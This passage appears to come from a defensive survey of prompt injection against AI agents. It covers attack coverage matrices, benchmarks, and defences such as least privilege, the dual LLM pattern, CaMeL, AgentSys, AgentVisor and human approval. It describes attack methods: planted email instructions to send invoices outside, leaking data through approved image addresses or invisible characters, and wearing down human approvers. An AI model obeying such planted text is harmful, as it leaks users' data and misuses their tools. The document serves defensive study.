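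The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The hijack rates come from 40 tasks, with 19 successes versus 11. If the two copies were equally good and the results independent, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups, which strengthens the evidence slightly. Simple attacks had already succeeded on these 40 tasks, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

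Differences other than repetition could also explain the result, because the two collections came from different tools. A cleaner experiment would compare equal-sized sets of attacks from one tool that differ only in how many techniques they use.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward for finding a new one. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before retraining. These results are good, but PIPETTE changed both the attacks and what the agent learned to do, so they don't show how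 much the added variety of attacks contributed.

### A test matrix

An operator can record both kinds of coverage in one table, with routes as rows and techniques as columns. The example below uses invented attack success rates for an office assistant and four of PIATLAS's six classes of technique. A dash means nobody ran the test.

| Route | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering |
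|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| External channels | 2% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Multi-turn manipulation | 3% | – | – | 7% |
| Scheduled prompts | – | – | – | – |
| Spread between agents | – | 14% | – | – |

The success rates in the 11 filled cells add up to 44%, so the average is 4%. Technique coverage is 100% because every column has at least one result. Route coverage is 80% because four of the five rows have a result, but only 55% of the cells are filled.

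The 4% average would be the same whether scheduled prompts never worked or always did. If they succeeded half the time with each technique, filling in that row would raise the average to about 16%. Leaving tests out can also improve the score. If the company dropped its one test of spread between agents, it could report an average of 3% for the same assistant.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban's LivePI benchmark tests OpenClaw agents through seven channels, with 12 techniques and five malicious goals. Many of the 420 possible combinations are impractical, such as hiding a program in a group chat message, so Zhao and colleagues ran 169. Email, local files and public web posts account for 150 of these, group chats for 15 and code repositories for 4.

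Across five models from early 2026, total attack success rates ranged from 10.7% (18 successes) to 29.6%. Zhao and colleagues also report that injection through group chats was "uniformly successful" on every model. If that means all 15 cases, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in only 3 of the other 154, or 1.9%. An operator who read only the total would not learn that the agent was fairly safe by email but followed instructions injected through group chats.

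The group chats also had the lowest technique coverage. Each was tested with only one technique, a plain request addressed to the agent, and it worked. An operator with a limited budget should probably try one simple attack in every row before adding a tenth technique to any one row.

A zero in the matrix also has to be backed by evidence that the planted text reached the model. Otherwise, an agent that never opens the hostile invitation looks as safe as one that reads it and refuses. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a traceable code in the injected text and followed it through 950 runs on six attack surfaces. The code reached every model every time, so the differences between models arose after they had read the text.

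## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A hijacked agent still needs tools to do most kinds of harm. The software around the model runs every tool call, so an operator can set limits there that apply regardless of what the model has read. The software can then block actions that the user's task doesn't need, without having to recognise an attack.

### Three limits on the office assistant

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to send recent invoices to an outside address. The assistant needs only the tools for listing and opening messages to write the summary. If the software gives it no other tools, it can't send anything. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current job requires.

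In a simple version of this defence, the model picks the tools for a task before it reads any outside data, and the software switches off the rest. Wen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 8.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed hardly changed (63.5% to 61.5%). The attacks that still succeeded probably used tools that the task needed. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to a supplier, the assistant must have the send tool, and a planted instruction can get the assistant to misuse it.

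A list of approved recipients helps in that case. The software lets the assistant write to colleagues and existing suppliers and rejects every other address, so the invoices can't go to a stranger. The list doesn't prevent harmful messages to people on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may want the assistant to email a coworker asking them to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. The list also has to cover every way data can leave the company. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through an image address on an approved Microsoft service.

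The third limit is to fix the assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text. Suppose the employee asks it to send today's schedule to Anna, a colleague. The assistant first commits to reading today's events and then emailing them to Anna. A hostile calendar invitation then can't add a step or change the address, but it can still change what the email says, because that text comes from the calendar.

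An operator can also divide the tools between agents, so that the agent reading outside text can't act on it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. With the tools divided, 2 of the attacks succeeded (0.31%). When the agents exchanged structured data instead of free text, without dividing the tools, 14.18% succeeded. The two measures together stopped every attack. However, an attacker who knew about the division might write different attacks.

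### Separating control from data

In 2023, Willison proposed a more thorough separation called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then use VAR1 in a tool call without seeing the address, which the software fills in when the call runs.

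*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) distinguishes between control flow and data flow, both of which such designs have to protect. Control flow is the choice and order of actions, and dividing the work between two models protects it. Data flow is the movement of values into those actions, such as an attacker's address ending up in a send command. Protecting data flow requires labels that record where each value came from.

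Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six design patterns in June 2025. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence which listed action it picks, by writing the request |
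| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content that those calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own item misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads outside text without tools | Tamper with the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools | Change the content that the program handles |
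| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

The paper applies the patterns to ten imagined applications but doesn't measure how well they work. For an email and calendar assistant, it argues that a fixed plan would barely reduce usefulness, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. It also describes how, when the employee is answering the attacker's own email, a hidden instruction could still get the assistant to look up further information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

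### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines a dual LLM design with labels on data. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. For the schedule request, it might look like this:

```
events = read_calendar("today")
summary = quarantined_model("format as a list", events)
send_email(to="anna@company.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the summary has those of the calendar entries. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. If one entry is a confidential meeting that Anna isn't allowed to know about, a rule can block the email. If the recipient's address had come from a supplier's message instead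 of the employee's request, a rule could require the employee's approval.

The decision to run or block a call therefore doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the "reference monitor" of 1970s computer security. A reference monitor checks every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

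According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL's developers also showed that data can leak through side channels, which are signals other than the values themselves. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private document contains a certain word, anyone who can see whether the next step ran learns whether the document contains that word. The labels follow values from one line to the next, so they can miss information revealed by whether a line ran.

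*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) identifies a more basic limitation of the dual LLM design, which is that the privileged model can't reason about content it can't see. The model can pass along a supplier's proposal as VAR1, but it can't read the proposal and decide that the finance team should see it first.

### AgentSys and AgentVisor

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys to keep more of that flexibility. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a meeting's date, time and place. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw email and returns only those fields. The email never enters the main agent's context, so a sentence planted in it can't stay there and influence every later step.

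The worker may need tools of its own. A validator must approve any call that would change something, such as one that sends a message. The validator is a language model that receives the user's request and the list of calls so far, but no tool results. If it rejects a call, another model strips instruction-like text from the email and the worker starts again.

With GPT-4o mini, this reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 0.78%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.4% against 63.5%). On ASB, a second public benchmark, the attack success rate was 4.25%. Isolating the raw text alone, without the validator or the cleaning step, reduced the AgentDojo attack success rate to 2.19%, but the agent then completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks.

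The boundary in AgentSys is weaker than its list of fields suggests, because the main agent's software checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, not that its fields match the list. An attacker can try to get an extra field added or to put an instruction in the field for the meeting's location. In the team's tests, attacks using an extra field succeeded 1.43% of the time. An automated attacker that rewrote its injections after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% of the time in the simulated bank.

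AgentVisor, the defence by Ying and colleagues, lets the agent read everything but has an isolated model review each tool call for permission, purpose and details. The reviewing model sees the operator's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned list of earlier calls, but not the email or web page that may have misled the agent.

When the reviewer rejects a call, it explains why, and the agent gets one chance to revise it. In a test of each component, agents under attack from outside content completed 66.7% of users' tasks when they could revise rejected calls and 13.3% when the reviewer only blocked them. The software runs the revised call without reviewing it again. Having the agent revise from the cleaned history instead of the raw text reduces the risk, but that history includes short summaries of tool results that could carry some of the attacker's wording.

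AgentVisor cut the success rate of attacks in outside content on GPT-4o from 45.1% to 0.7% for the most effective of seven attack wordings. Without the purpose check, the average success rate of such attacks rose to 13.3%. Direct injections failed in all seven wordings. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, so the method doesn't need a reviewer stronger than the agent. But a language model makes every decision, and the tests covered only handwritten attacks.

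### Comparing the costs

The table shows results on AgentDojo. The last system listed, Progent, checks each tool call against written rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use.

| System | Agent's model | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as Narisetty and colleagues report it | o3 | 0% within its threat model | 84% → 77% | 2.8 times the tokens |
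| CaMeL, rerun by Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 30.7% → 0% | 48.3% → 33.4% | 7.4 times the tokens |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 48.3% → 52.9% | 4.0 times the tokens |
| AgentVisor, strongest wording | GPT-4o | 45.1% → 0.7% | 57.7% → 63.8% | 1.4 times the time, or 1.7 under attack |
| Progent, rerun by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% | About 15 times the model calls |

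The two CaMeL results show how much the model matters, because it has to write a correct program before seeing any data. This is hard, and GPT-4o mini is much worse at it than o3. Without an attack, the rerun completed 30.0% of tasks, less than half the undefended rate. Wen and colleagues were also testing CaMeL as a rival to their own system, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models write code far better, so CaMeL probably reduces task completion by less now.

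Most of these figures come from tests with fixed attacks. Twelve defences looked strong in tests of this kind, but Nasr and colleagues beat them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, the language model that writes its rules and can loosen them after reading tool results. The attack described the harmful action as a routine, authorised step. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

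That is encouraging but weak evidence. The milder wording may also have been less persuasive to the agent, and the test used one small model and eight user tasks in each of three settings. It also didn't include attacks that use only actions the rules already allow, which might work better.

### Intent capsules

OWASP's guidance on goal hijack includes an "intent capsule", which binds a declared goal to each execution cycle. The agent's software would record the approved goal and its limits at the start, then attach that record to every cycle. Each action would have to fit the record, even if the model's stated goal had changed.

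The open-source project Bernstein implements this with *intent capsules*, which it builds from approved plans. Each capsule contains a hash of the goal (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text), the kinds of action allowed, the files the agent may change, the outside connections it may make, a reference to a cost limit and an expiry time. The hash can prove that the goal is unchanged, but it can't show whether sending an email serves that goal. The capsule has to rely on its lists of permitted actions and connections to block actions that don't, which makes it a form of least privilege with a tamper-evident record.

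There seems to be no published test of OWASP's capsule. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* lists four controls for goal hijack. None of them mentions the capsule, although one requires software or a person to validate intent before high-impact actions.

Other designs show what a capsule would need. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares its intent, and the model can't write or change it. If R_Ψ is the set of resources the intent permits and R_S is the set the agent may already use, the software accepts the declaration only if

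R_Ψ ⊆ R_S.

Under the same condition on types of action, a declared intent can remove permissions but never add them, so a false declaration can't give an agent access it didn't already have.

The system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) checks each operation against the task the user submitted and any follow-up messages from the user, but never against the rest of the conversation. A hijacked model tends to repeat the addresses and files named in the planted text. If the system treated that output as evidence of what the user wanted, the planted text could get the attacker's action approved. Because follow-up messages extend the task, a hostile line that the user pastes into one could still have this effect.

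### Human approval and its weaknesses

Several of these designs ask a person to decide when the software can't. In its year of attacks on deployed agents, Microsoft's red team exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness. The team reports a "very high frequency" but gives no counts.

Some attacks bypassed human approval by tiring people with requests until they approved without reading. Others exploited systems that didn't always ask for approval, or escalated gradually.

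Reviewers tire of checking requests when almost all of them are harmless. If an employee sees 20 requests a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, they will see one they should refuse about every 50 working days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the interface matters. Reviewing an email is easy on a desktop screen but much harder by voice on a smartwatch, and even a careful reader can't see data hidden in invisible characters.

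Microsoft proposes several remedies:

- The software should break a combined action into its parts before asking.
- It should write the summary from the actual tool calls, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action in harmless words.
- Fixed rules should decide when to ask, so that the model can't be talked out of asking.
- Actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage should need stricter approval.
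- The operator should watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

Breaking an action into parts shows the employee more of what will happen but also gives them more to read. Stricter approval for the riskiest actions can offset the extra reading if the software stops asking for approval of harmless ones. Microsoft doesn't report how often its red team got past a system with all these remedies in place.

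### Defences by route

In the table, "strong" means a defence should stop most attempts to add or redirect an action. "Tested" marks entries with experimental support, and the other entries are judgements based on how each defence works.

| Defence | Direct injection | External channels | Multi-turn manipulation | Scheduled prompts | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools limited to the task or role | Little (tested) | Partial (tested) | Partial | Partial | Partial (tested) |
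| Approved recipients | Leaks only | Leaks only | Leaks only | Leaks only | Leaks only |
| Plan fixed before reading, as in CaMeL | None | Strong (tested) | Planted text only | Strong if the text stays out of memory | Strong if agents treat messages as data |
| AgentSys | None | Strong (tested) | Planted text only | Strong if the text stays out of memory | Unknown |
| AgentVisor | Strong if the operator's rules are specific (tested) | Strong (tested) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
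| Human approval | Only if someone else approves | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Signed messages | None | None | None | None | Forged messages only |
| Session or baseline monitoring | Little | Little | Partial (tested) | Partial | Little |

The entries for tool limits rely partly on Paul and Nandy's test of a six-agent system. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt to call other tools, but direct injection succeeded as often as before. The successful injections must have worked through tools or messages that the role allowed.

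Limiting the agent to approved recipients is the only defence in the table that works the same way on every route, because the check happens when the agent sends data out. It protects only against leaks, but it does so even when an attack comes in by a route the operator has missed.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

False data, such as a forged account number, can still misdirect a payment that the user requested. CaMeL's labels could show that the number came from an email, but many genuine account numbers also come from emails. The payment tool would have to compare the number with the company's supplier records. When the output is only text, such as a misleading summary of a contract, there may be no tool call to check. Preventing that harm is explicitly outside CaMeL's goals.

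Any defence that judges an agent's actions by the user's request fails when a hostile user has real permissions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) therefore leaves the user's request out of its trusted specification, which it builds from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's design. It then judges the request against that specification. For the airline's support agent, the rule about fee waivers belongs in the waiver tool, which can look up whether the airline cancelled the flight. A customer then can't get around the rule by persuading the model.

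An attacker may also corrupt the goal before the agent fixes its plan. A planning model that never reads email still reads tool descriptions, saved memories and whatever the user pastes. *SPA* (2026) notes that a malicious description can bias the choice of tools before any tool has run. Fixing the plan then preserves the attacker's influence. Microsoft advises operators to treat tool descriptions as code, keep to a reviewed version and check every change. Data labels carry a similar risk if they are wrong or missing at the source. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, another system that labels data, treats text as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

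The hardest tasks to protect are those whose plan must depend on what the agent reads, which Narisetty and colleagues call the deepest open problem for these defences. Some of these tasks can still be planned in advance. If the employee asks the assistant to add an event whenever an email is a meeting request, the plan can include that branch, and the quarantined model only has to answer yes or no. An attacker could then cause an unwanted calendar entry but nothing worse. A request such as "Do what Anna asks in her email" doesn't limit the possible actions in this way. The operator can set limits, for example by allowing the assistant to draft replies and book rooms but not to pay or delete anything. Any request from Anna that falls outside those limits will then have to wait for the employee.
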